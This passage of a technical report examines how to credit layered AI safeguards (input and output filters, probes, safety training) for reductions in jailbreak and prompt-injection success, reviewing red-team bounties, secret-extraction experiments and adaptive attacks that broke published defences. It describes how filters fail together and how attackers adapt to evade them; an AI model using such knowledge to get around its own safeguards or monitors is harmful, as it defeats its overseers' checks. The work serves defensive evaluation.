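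Splitting the overlap equally is a convention that seems fair, not a fact about how the filters work. The input filter's credit fell from 28 points to 15 when the output filter was added, although the input filter itself had not changed. A manager who read "15 points" as the loss from removing the input filter would greatly overestimate that loss, which is 2 points.

A component can also have a negative share. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common additions to AI agents, such as tools, memory and instructions to plan, and measured how well the agents answered questions, with no attackers involved. Access to tools accounted for about 70% of the credit on one test, while planning instructions lowered the score on average. Credit also varied with the task and the model. On one set of questions, asking the model to reflect on its work made a tool-using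 agent worse when the model was small and better when it was larger. Retraining a model can raise the ASR on a fixed list of attacks, whereas adding a filter that only blocks cannot.

### When filters miss the same attacks

If the two filters failed independently, both together would do much better than 8%. Of the 40 attacks that beat the bare model, the input filter misses 12, or 30%, and the output filter misses 10, or 25%. With independent failures, both filters would miss 7.5% of the 40, which is 3 attacks. They actually both miss 8, which is much closer to the worst possible result of 10, where the input filter misses everything the output filter misses.

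Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all include defence in depth, the practice of stacking several imperfect protections, in their safety plans. The argument for it is usually the multiplication above, which is rarely checked. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, shows how much the result depends on whether layers fail independently. Against one kind of attack it relies on four of its layers, with estimated miss rates of 30%, 15%, 20% and 5%. If they fail independently, 0.045% of attacks get through. If their failures have a correlation of 0.7, about 8% get through, nearly 180 times as many.

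For two filters that see the same attacks, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the filters' own miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With 0.30 and 0.25, a joint miss rate of 8 in 40 means that ρ is about 0.63.

Correlations are hard to picture, so Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, converts the joint miss rate into a number of independent layers:

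n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

The two filters in the example are equivalent to ln 0.20 / ln √(0.30 × 0.25) ≈ 1.24 independent layers.

Yang applied this to checks on the actions of AI agents, using 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Two language model judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. Pairs of judges gave as much protection as 1.2 to 1.6 independent layers, and using judges from different companies helped little. Pairing a judge with a list of fixed text-matching rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, and the pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

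These results don't show that everyone should add simple rules. Yang found no link between the rules and the judges, but could not establish that they were independent. On actions from a field they weren't written for, the rules missed 53%, and a layer that misses that many is not much help even if it is independent. Nobody was trying to evade the checks, and Yang notes that someone familiar with the rules could phrase a harmful action to avoid all of them.

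A component's own score can also improve without any benefit to the system. When Yang extended the rules, their miss rate on their own fell by a fifth. With three judges already in place, the extension did not help the system catch any more actions, because the judges were already catching the ones that the extended rules newly caught.

Filters can fail together because they share training data or an underlying model, or because some attacks are harder than others. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers make correlated errors, and treats as an open question whether the layers around an AI agent fail independently enough to give real assurance. To see how attack difficulty alone can produce a correlation, suppose that 15 of the 40 attacks are skilful and 25 are clumsy. Both filters catch all the clumsy ones. On the skilful ones they fail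 independently, the input filter 80% of the time and the output filter two thirds of the time. The input filter then misses 12 attacks, the output filter misses 10, and 8 get past both, as in the example. The correlation comes entirely from mixing easy attacks with hard ones, and would vanish if the list contained only the 15 skilful attacks.

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around a small open model, attacked each one separately, and compared which of 100 harmful requests got past each. Excluding the strongest safeguard, the average correlation between pairs of safeguards was 0.585, but it fell to 0.171 after they adjusted for how readily the model complied with each request when it had no safeguards. Two runs of the same attack on the model without safeguards had a correlation of 0.62, so most of the apparent shared weakness was present without the safeguards. Yang's estimates of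 the part due to difficulty ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how he measured difficulty and counted misses. A correlation therefore depends on both the safeguards and the list of attacks, and a developer shouldn't assume it holds for a different list.

### The price in harmless requests

A filter that blocks everything has an ASR of zero. Any filter with an adjustable threshold can be set to catch more attacks, but it will then also refuse more harmless requests. Two filters can therefore be compared fairly only at the same benign refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the system wrongly refuses.

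Suppose the input filter in the example refuses 1% of harmless requests and the output filter refuses 6%. The output filter's slightly larger share of the gain, 17 points compared with 15, might then be due only to its being stricter. If the engineers tightened the input filter until it also refused 6% of harmless requests, its share might well be the larger one.

With both filters on, the system refuses between 6% and 7% of harmless requests. To show what the added layer contributes, it should also be compared with a single filter tightened until it refuses the same share. If the output filter alone could reach an ASR of 8% at that setting, the company would not need the input filter for these attacks.

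McKenzie and colleagues dealt with this by adjusting the thresholds so that every set of filters they compared refused 15% of harmless requests. They considered that rate impractically high for most products, so blocking harmful requests was easier in their tests than it would be in real use.

Safeguards that block harmless requests at the same rate on one set may block them at different rates on another. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each adjustable safeguard to block 1% of ordinary instructions, then tested harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones. The model alone refused 8% of these. One of the adjustable safeguards left the refusal rate at 8%, and another raised it to 26%.

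Refusals of harmless requests didn't add up either. When each of the seven safeguards was tested alone, 60% of these requests were refused by at least one of them. The assembled system refused 83%, including 23 requests out of 100 that no safeguard had refused alone. Some safeguards changed the text passing through the system instead of just blocking it, which altered the text the others received. The formula at the start of this section does not cover such safeguards, and an evaluator can't work out their combined effect from separate tests.

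### What an outsider can work out

An outsider tests the company's product before and after the update and gets 40% and 8%. Let x be the ASR with only the input filter on, and y the ASR with only the output filter on. The input filter's Shapley share is

((40 − x) + (y − 8)) / 2 = 16 + (y − x) / 2

With x = 12 and y = 10 this gives 15 points, but the outsider knows neither number. The input filter's share could be the full 32 points if it produces the whole gain (x = 8, y = 40), or zero if it contributes nothing (x = 40, y = 8). The outsider sees 40% and 8% in every case. Testing ten thousand attacks instead of a hundred would make those two figures more precise but would not narrow the range of possible shares.

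That is the favourable case, in which the outsider knows that the company added two filters and did not change the model. If the company may also have retrained the model, there are three components and eight combinations, and the outsider has seen two of them. Perhaps there are no filters and retraining produced the whole 32-point gain.

Or the new model may be worse than the old one. Suppose that 60 of the 100 attacks would succeed against it without filters, and that the new filters would have cut the old model's rate to 6%. Counted as one component, the two filters gain 34 points on the old model and 52 on the new one, so their share is the average, 43. Replacing the model loses 20 points without filters and 2 points with them, so its share is −11. The total is still 32. Outsiders can't distinguish a company that made its model easier to attack and compensated with filters from one that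 trained its model well.

The evidence an outsider can use to attribute a gain to particular components depends on their access, which McKenzie and colleagues describe along two dimensions. The first is separability, or how far a tester can test the components separately. With separable access, a tester can run each component directly. With semi-separable access, every request must go through the whole system, but the tester can tell which component blocked it. With inseparable access, the tester sees only the final result. The second dimension is whether the tester can see inside the components or gets only a yes or no from each filter. A filter's scores would help with attribution, because a tester could recalculate the results for any threshold and compare filters at the same rate of refusing benign requests.

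Many commercial systems have been semi-separable. In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues found that the interface for Claude Opus 4 showed which component had blocked a request, and that they could infer this for GPT-5 from the system's behavior. Anthropic's current documentation lists three kinds of refusal: a classifier's block has a special stop reason, a failed input check returns an error code, and the model's own refusal is returned as ordinary text. A change of model can also indicate which component acted. In Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, a substitute model for Claude Fable 5 takes over only when a safety classifier has declined the request.

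Suppose the company's block codes show which filter stopped each request, which would take the company almost no effort. The outsider counts 8 successful attacks and 4 that the output filter stopped. Those 12 got past both the input filter and the model, so x must be 12, provided that the output filter raised no false alarms. Masking still leaves y uncertain, because nobody knows what the output filter would have done with the requests that never reached it. It blocks at least the 4 attacks already counted, so y is between 8 and 36. The input filter's share is then between 14 and 28 points, a narrower range than the 0 to 32 points possible without that information.

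Timing gives a rougher version of the same information. An immediate block suggests the input filter, and a block partway through an answer suggests the output filter. Attackers can use these clues too, so McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to make all refusals look alike and to run every stage after an early one has flagged the request, so that the delay doesn't reveal which stage flagged it. This advice is sensible for security, but following it would return an outside evaluator to the range of 0 to 32. A developer could reduce this conflict by giving block codes only to approved testers.

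Some developers offer a filter as a separate service, as OpenAI does with its Moderation API. If the company in the example did this with its output filter, the outsider could run the 40 harmful replies collected before the update through it and find that 10 pass. That gives y, and with x from the block codes, the outsider has the full answer of 15 and 17. This works only if the separate filter is the same version, with the same threshold, as the one inside the product, which outsiders usually cannot confirm.

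An older snapshot of the model would help to separate the effect of training from that of the filters, since a tester could run the old and new models behind the same filters. But the filters can change while the model's name stays the same. On August 6, 2026, for example, Anthropic updated the biology classifier for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on its own platform, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. During the delay, anyone who sent the same requests through Anthropic's platform and one of the others could have compared the old filter with the new one, as long as nothing else differed between the platforms. A tester may also get a different model from the one requested. Yang requested a particular model as a judge and found that an older version had answered in 50 of 112 batches.

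If testers could switch each component on and off, they could fill in the whole table at the start of this section and work out how the gain divides among the components for a fixed list of attacks. Developers can do this, and official evaluators are sometimes given switches for a few components.

### Dividing the worst case

All of these calculations use a fixed list of 100 attacks. A real attacker changes the attack when the defences change, so for worst-case robustness each entry in the table must be the highest success rate anyone could reach against that combination within the budget. Adding the output filter, for example, may make the best attack on the bare model useless, and the best attack may then be one that nobody would bother with if the filter weren't there.

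The evaluator has to repeat the search for attacks for every combination of components. If each of k components can be on or off, there are 2^k combinations: 4 for two components, 128 for seven and 1,024 for ten. Liu could run all 32 combinations of five components because each run only involved asking a list of questions. Searching for attacks costs more. McKenzie and colleagues spent about $1,000 on computing for their most expensive attack on a single system, not counting earlier trials. At that price, 128 combinations would cost about $128,000, plus the researchers' time. An evaluator can save money by averaging over a random sample of the orders in which components can be added, but this makes each component's share of the gain less certain.

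A search that fails to find the best attack makes a combination of components look stronger than it is, and a component's credit is the difference between two such results. The input filter, for example, gets too much credit if the search went badly with the filter on, and too little if it went badly with the filter off. The evaluator won't know whether the filter's share is too high or too low.

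The shares can also change greatly with the attacker. Suppose that a skilled attacker who adapts to each combination in the example reaches 90% with no filters, 80% against the input filter, 30% against the output filter and 28% against both. The gain is now 62 points. The input filter's share is (10 + 2) / 2, or 6 points, and the output filter's is (60 + 52) / 2, or 56. The output filter now accounts for about nine tenths of the gain, although the two filters looked about equally useful against the fixed list.

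Similarly, one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's filters blocked every attack of one type and none of another at the same threshold. Their strongest safeguard cut the success rate of one adaptive attack from 74% to 3%, but a different attack with a thirtieth of the search budget succeeded against it 19% of the time.

They also checked whether separate tests of each safeguard could stand in for an attack on the whole system. They left out the strongest safeguard because almost no attacks succeeded with it in place, which left little to compare. They ran adaptive attacks on each of the other six separately. For 47% of the harmful requests, all six attacks succeeded, which would be the natural estimate of the ASR for the six together. An attack on the assembled six succeeded on 57%. The best single safeguard of the six had an ASR of 65%, so the estimated improvement over that safeguard was 17 points,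 while the actual improvement was 7. Chance may explain part of the difference, since the estimate counts a request only if all six separate campaigns succeeded on it, and any one of them can fail through bad luck. Estimates for four pairs of safeguards showed the same bias, and no pair did better than its stronger safeguard alone.

In principle the error could go the other way. If a different attack could get past each of two filters but no single attack could get past both, two weak filters would make a strong system. Researchers hoped for this with image classifiers. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested three defences that each combined several weaker ones, two of them designed so that the parts would work well together. An attacker who adapted to the combination beat all three. The language models that Alotaibi and Ahmed used are small and date from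 2023, so the percentages may not apply to current commercial systems. But on a second model that refused far more readily, the estimate from separate tests was again too low, at 1.3% against a measured 6.3%.

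## Experiments on systems whose parts are known

Researchers can switch a system's components on and off if they build it from open models or work for the company that owns it. In most of their published experiments, filters stopped far more attacks than the model's own training did. But how much a filter seemed to help depended on which attacks were tested and, in one case, on a judge that worked the same way as the filter.

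### Swapping one filter for another

McKenzie and colleagues, who work at the research organisation FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, published the code for their system, so anyone can study its parts separately. The system uses Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, to answer requests. A single filter model checks each request and then each reply. The team tried six filter models, all smaller than Qwen3-14B, and used the thresholds described earlier, at which every version refused 15% of harmless requests.

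The attacker had black-box access and used three existing attacks that did not react to the filters. These attacks made 40, 200 and 1,000 tries per request, and an attack succeeded on a request if any try worked. The requests came from StrongREJECT, which has 313 requests on subjects from illegal goods to disinformation, and ClearHarm, which contains only requests for information that could cause severe harm. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack did best.

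| Filter model | StrongREJECT | ClearHarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 57% | 84% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47% | 77% |
| WildGuard | 41% | 100% |
| Qwen3 with written instructions | 33% | 9% |
| ShieldGemma | 24% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 with written instructions | 12% | 0% |

The best filter was Gemma 2, a general-purpose Google model that the team had given only instructions and a few examples. It did better than ShieldGemma, which Google made by training the same base model to be a filter. However, the team had written the instructions with dangerous information in mind, so they suit ClearHarm particularly well.

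The choice of list of requests mattered as much as the choice of filter. With WildGuard in place, the attack that made 200 tries succeeded on 4% of the StrongREJECT requests and on every ClearHarm request. Someone who tested only StrongREJECT would have thought WildGuard stopped this attack almost completely. The experiment can't show whether checking requests or checking replies helped more, because the team always changed both filters together.

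The same team then designed an attack for layered systems, and it succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm requests despite the Gemma 2 filter. Against the three existing attacks, the filter had lowered the best success rate from 100% to 0%, a reduction of 100 points. If the attacker can also use the new attack, and chooses the best attack for the system with and without the filter, the rate falls from 100% to 71%, a reduction of 29 points for the same model, filter and requests.

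### Removing the filters

Anthropic has published results for filters that it built for its own products. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes input and output filters trained on examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. In the prototype, both filters were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded.

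The company invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

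The team then took a random tenth of the prompts from this programme and ran them against four versions of the system:

| Version | ASR |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input filter | 2% |
| Safety training and both filters | 0.5% |

Even the model without safety training gave few harmful answers, probably because the attackers had reworded the questions so heavily to get past the safeguards. In the table, the input filter seems to account for 12 points of the reduction in the success rate and the output filter for only 1.5, but masking may have hidden much of the output filter's effect. Sharma and colleagues give no figure for the output filter alone. By itself, it could have left the success rate anywhere from 0.5% to 12.5%. Averaged over both orders of adding the filters, the input filter's share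 of the 13.5 points is therefore between 6 and 12, and at the lower end of that range the output filter would have contributed more.

One apparent universal jailbreak was caused by a software fault rather than a weakness in either filter. After the output filter correctly flagged a reply, the fault let users receive up to 128 more tokens. An ablation that only replaces models and filters would not reveal such a fault, because the code that connects them stays the same.

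Anthropic's next version was practical enough to deploy. Its filters were based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and protected a later release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They covered chemical weapons. On 5,681 attack prompts of kinds absent from the filters' training, they cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%. They added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals increased more noticeably on harmless chemistry questions.

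These results also suggest how much safety training helped on its own. Before the test, the team had discarded prompts that failed against a model without safety training, so nearly all the remaining prompts would have worked on such a model. With safety training, 86% worked, so the training stopped about one attack in seven. In the prototype test it stopped about one in eight. Both figures come from prompts that people or programs had designed to defeat safety training, so they don't measure how well the training handles plain harmful requests.

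Anthropic's comparison of trained and prompted filters gave the opposite result to the one with Gemma 2. The trained Haiku filters stopped more attacks than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to act as a filter, even when Sonnet was given 32 examples. They also refused fewer harmless requests and cost less. Training a filter can evidently help, but how much it helps depends on the training data and how closely the test matches them.

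### When several parts change together

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four generations of these filters. The first has separate input and output filters. The second is a single filter that reads the reply together with the request, which makes disguised replies easier to recognise. The third has two stages, with a filter that needs little compute checking all traffic and passing about 10% of it to a better filter. The fourth replaces the first-stage filter with a probe, a very simple classifier that reads numbers the guarded model has already computed, so it needs almost no extra compute.

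Anthropic again paid people to attack each system. The team counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got the system to answer at least six of eight weapons questions with half as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 13 in 695,000 queries | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
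| Single filter | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe and filter | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The evidence that cost fell is convincing because it doesn't depend on how hard anyone tried to break the system. But part of the reduction came from newer underlying models and faster software, not the new arrangement of filters. Updating the second-stage filter alone made it three times cheaper.

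The gain in robustness is harder to attribute because the guarded model changed along with the filters. The separate filters guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the single filter and the two-stage version guarded Claude Opus 4, and the latest version guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the payments. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the move from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 matters much, because the 2025 experiments had shown that the filters largely determine the system's robustness. But those experiments used older models, and the attackers' prompts had been tailored to other filters.

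The counts are also small. Suppose the separate filters and the single filter were equally robust, and every query had the same chance of exposing a vulnerability. The single filter would still account for two or fewer of the 15 discoveries about a quarter of the time, because it received fewer queries. The same calculation for the separate filters and the latest version gives about 15%. The trend may well be real, but these figures alone are weak evidence for it.

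The two-stage version also shows how a discovery rate can differ from the worst case. Its discovery rate was less than half that of the separate filters, and no attack in the bounty programme got answers to all eight questions. But expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort.

A test on fixed data gives clearer evidence about individual parts. The team ran different filters on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, with every filter set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats. The probe alone let through about 1.4% of attacks, almost matching a filter built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the probe with that filter worked better than combining two separate filter models, although the probe uses far less compute. The probe's scores were less correlated with the filter's than the two filter models' scores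 were with each other, which fits the earlier point that layers help most when they miss different attacks.

This test has limits too. Every filter was set to flag 0.1% of ordinary chats, which hides the fact that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other filters did. The attacks were also fixed, so nobody was trying to evade the probe. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a much simpler probe on a small open model. It blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests, but none of 300 attacks that adapted to it. Anthropic's probe is better, and attackers found only one serious vulnerability in about 1,700 hours of testing the complete system, but they were attacking the probe and the filter together.

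Filters can also help when an attack gets past them, because the attack may make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a difficult science test. It normally scored 74%, but it scored 32% and 49% under two attacks of the kind that had evaded the older filters. A success rate that counts any harmful answer would not reflect this benefit, which is one reason Anthropic's judges compare the detail in a reply with what an unguarded model would provide.

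### A filter that knew the secrets

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim for output filters. The team, from the University of Michigan and Swept AI, which sells security testing, hid three secrets in a chatbot's instructions: a login token, a database identifier and an escalation code. The chatbot ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the built-in safety filters off. An automated attacker with black-box access, running on the same model, sent up to 500 rounds of ten attacks and revised them in response to the replies.

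The team tried nine configurations in more than 20,000 attacks: no defence, six single defences, all six combined, and the combination without its output filter. Each reply received a leak score, with 0.3 for each secret and smaller amounts for the chatbot's name or a run of seven words from its instructions. A reply containing all three secrets therefore scored at least 0.9. The unprotected chatbot gave up everything within nine rounds, and the other defences lasted as follows:

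| Defence | Round in which the score reached 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Screening of requests | 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Ranking of instructions by priority | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the other instructions | 277 |
| Output filter | Not reached in 500 |
| All six combined | Not reached in 500 |

The output filter blocked any reply that contained pieces of the chatbot's instructions. Deep and colleagues recorded no leaks in three runs of 500 rounds with this filter alone, or in three more with all six defences. They report a total of 15,000 attacks for these runs, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000. They conclude that ordinary software should enforce security, because the model is the target of the attacks.

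The team's ablation supports a weaker conclusion than "only output filtering held". When they removed the output filter from the full combination, 23 of 5,000 attacks produced a leak, but the highest score was 0.1, so no reply contained a secret. The five remaining defences had each failed alone within 277 rounds, yet together they protected all three secrets for 500 rounds. The original claim is true if a few words of the instructions count as a leak. If only secrets count, the other five defences together also held, though the team tested that combination in just one campaign.

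The judge is a bigger problem because the filter and the leak score both matched exact pieces of the same text, so the filter blocked practically everything the score could count. This is the copycat filter from the discussion of judges, and it makes a score of zero almost inevitable. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both would miss a secret the model had reworded or encoded. The attacker also used the leak score to choose which attacks to develop further, so nothing steered it toward leaks the filter would miss.

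The experiment therefore shows that a simple text match reliably blocks exact copies of a known secret. This is useful for a company that has to keep a password where a chatbot can access it, though Deep and colleagues advise against doing so. The result has little bearing on harmful knowledge, because no list could contain every way of explaining how to make a weapon. Anthropic therefore trains a model to recognise such explanations, but a trained filter can make mistakes that an attacker can search for, so it lacks the reliability that is the text match's main advantage.

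An agent with tools can also do harm through its actions, such as making a payment or deleting a file. It could send a secret to someone through a tool without putting it in a reply, so a filter would have to check every tool call as well. Fixed rules can do some of this checking, but Yang's rules missed about half of the bad actions in an unfamiliar field. Deep and colleagues did not test agents, and their attacker typed every attack as the user, so their results don't cover injections through web pages or documents. They also don't report a benign refusal rate, although a filter that blocks pieces of ordinary instructions could block harmless replies too.

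### Whether the model or the filters get the credit

Alotaibi and Ahmed put the same safeguards around two open models, which makes it possible to compare changing the model with adding a filter. Their main attack, which tried about 720 prompts per request, had a success rate of 74% against Vicuna and 15% against the more strictly trained Llama 2. Their strongest safeguard, a guard model (a separate classifier that reads both requests and replies), cut these rates to 3% and about 1%.

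Changing the model thus improved the result by 59 points without the guard model and only about 2 with it. Adding the guard model improved it by 71 points on Vicuna and 13 on Llama 2. Averaged over the two orders in which these changes can be made, the improvement is about 42 points for the guard model and about 30 for the change of model.

Even 30 points probably overstates Llama 2's robustness. The researchers found prompts by attacking Llama 2 behind a different safeguard, and those prompts succeeded on 42% of requests when used against the model alone, so 15% was far from its worst case. Without any filter, Llama 2 also refused 50% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 8% for Vicuna, so some of its apparent robustness was a tendency to refuse anything that looked suspicious.

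The guard model's credit was no more stable. The attack with a smaller search budget, which got past it more often, also changed the ranking of safeguards:

| Safeguard on Vicuna | Attack with about 720 tries | Attack with 24 tries | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Written reminder to refuse harmful requests | 75% | 7% | 39% |

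The results of the larger attack alone would support keeping the guard model and dropping the reminder, while those of the smaller attack suggest the opposite. However, the reminder also made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

Counting blocked prompts can be just as misleading. On Llama 2, one of the probes blocked 64% of a shared set of attack prompts but hardly changed the attack success rate, because the model would have refused nearly all of those prompts anyway. A developer who published the 64% as a measure of protection would overstate the probe's contribution.

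Some researchers do find that safety training makes the model more robust. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) compares a safety-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B with an unaligned model and reports that attacks succeeded less often against the trained version under every defence tested. This is compatible with Anthropic's results, because Anthropic compared training with filters on prompts that already defeat training, so most of the remaining protection had to come from the filters.

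The strength of the attacker probably explains much of the disagreement. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent plain harmful requests to Vicuna, only 7% succeeded, so a filter could have lowered the success rate by at most 7 points. With the larger attack, a filter could have lowered it by up to 74 points. Safety training looks good in tests with many naive requests, and filters look good in tests with attacks that already get past the training, so a developer could make either one look decisive by choosing the requests.

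Deep and colleagues also found large differences between models. With no added defences and each company's default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all three secrets within 10 rounds, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its highest leak score. But each model served as its own attacker, so Claude may have been a tougher target, or a weaker or less willing attacker. Using the same attacker against all three models would have separated these explanations.

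### From open replicas to commercial systems

McKenzie and colleagues modelled their system on Anthropic's and expect their general findings to hold for stronger systems. They have some direct evidence for this, because they found vulnerabilities in both Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 using the idea of attacking each component in turn. The companies fixed some of these vulnerabilities.

The detailed results transferred less well to Opus 4. One existing attack had succeeded on 99% of ClearHarm requests against the unfiltered replica but was ineffective against Opus 4. The replica also lacked account monitoring. The team's early experiments on Opus 4 sent so many harmful requests that Anthropic would have banned the account if it had not approved the research. An ordinary attacker would need new accounts or a less detectable method, and the replica's success rates don't reflect either requirement.

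The replica's filters also waited for the complete reply, whereas Anthropic's check it as the model writes, which can let the start of a harmful answer through but also rules out some attacks. The replica refused 15% of harmless test requests, while Anthropic's latest system refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. These rates come from different kinds of requests, but a commercial developer clearly has much less freedom to block anything doubtful. It can make up for this with larger models and private training data.

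Replicas are therefore better for testing attribution methods than for estimating how much a commercial filter contributes to robustness. They can show that a filter's rank changes with the attack, or that a judge resembles a filter too closely, and anyone with the code can check the result. A commercial filter's contribution has to be measured on the commercial system, and so far the figures come mainly from the developer. Anthropic could narrow the range of estimates considerably by also publishing the attack success rate from its 2025 ablation with only the output filter on.

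## Experiments comparing fixed and adaptive attacks

A defence that stops every attack on a published list may still fail against others. Researchers check this by testing the same defence twice, once with a fixed set of attacks and once with an adaptive attacker, who sees how the system responds and revises the attack. If the model, the attacker's goals and the judge stay the same, the difference between the two attack success rates (ASRs) measures how much the fixed test overstated the defence's resistance. The real overstatement may be larger, since a better attacker might succeed more often.

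The experiment also needs a run without the defence. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a test suite for prompt injection, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so even a defence that did nothing would have an attack success rate close to zero on that model. AutoDojo's adaptive attacker sometimes did worse than the fixed attacks, especially against weak defences, because the rules barred it from reusing those attacks. A real attacker could try both, so the higher of the two success rates is the better estimate of the worst case.

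### How defences for image classifiers failed

Researchers learned to distrust fixed tests through work on image classifiers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences presented at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, as able to withstand attackers with white-box access. Seven did well because they hid the signal that standard attack programs use to search for errors, without removing the errors. Attacks that allowed for this broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the limits set by the original papers. The six classifiers' accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9%. A good adaptive test does not break every defence, however. One of the two remaining defences, which trains the classifier on attacks generated during training, kept an accuracy of 47%.

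Athalye and his co-authors also listed warning signs of a faulty test. Most follow from the principle that an attacker with more power should never do worse. If black-box attacks beat white-box ones, or random guessing finds errors that a systematic search missed, the attack that should have been stronger is probably broken, and the defence's score is weak evidence of robustness.

In response to the criticism, researchers began testing new defences with adaptive attacks, which featured in almost no evaluations in 2017 but in nearly all of them by 2020. Yet when Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested 13 defences from leading conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, they got past every one and found that most added no robustness. The defences' inventors had often reused an attack built to beat an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr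 and colleagues used only known techniques, but more carefully. They also had the source code of all 13 defences, which outsiders lack for a closed AI system.

A checklist alone could not solve this problem. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) offers one, but describes its items as "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warns against following them blindly. A revised version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answers the items one by one. For example, it states a threat model, plots attack success against the size of the allowed change, and compares its adaptive attacks with random search.

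*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a more direct test of the attacker. The evaluator alters the defended classifier so that it certainly has a weakness, then runs the same attack on it. If the attack cannot find this known weakness, it is too weak to show that another classifier has none. The result would also help estimate the detection probability that Kaur's calculation requires.

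Despite better testing, there is no good general defence for images. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), training on attacks is still the best defence in practice, but it scales poorly to large models and does not generalise to other threat models.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that research on language models later repeated the early mistakes. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections. For each defence, they chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. The inventors of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

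| Kind of defence | Defence | ASR under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions added to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training of the model | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Check that relies on a secret | Data Sentinel | over 80% |
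| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The contrast between fixed and adaptive attacks is clearest on AgentDojo, a widely used collection of simulated tasks for AI agents, such as handling email and booking travel. With AgentDojo's own fixed attacks, the success rate was as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure, which meant using different tasks and models.

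The two figures for MELON show roughly how much keeping a defense's design secret helps. The attack already succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the design, and knowing the design raised the success rate by 19 percentage points.

The automated attackers had some advantages that customers of a closed system would lack, such as seeing a filter's confidence score after every attempt to get past it. People with less information still succeeded. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attempted 40 challenges and collectively beat them all. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 69 on MELON. On a subset of the challenges, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants 100%. This comparison favors the humans because it sets one program against the combined results of a crowd, but it does show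 that the program's 69% was well short of the worst case.

The team checked the successful attacks by hand, which was sensible because one automated attacker had learned to exploit a flaw in the scoring. The main limitation for this report is that they attacked each defence separately. They say that stacking several filters did not stop them either, but a commercial system may also have account monitoring and a more robust model. Only one of the 12 defences, Google's Model Armor, was proprietary.

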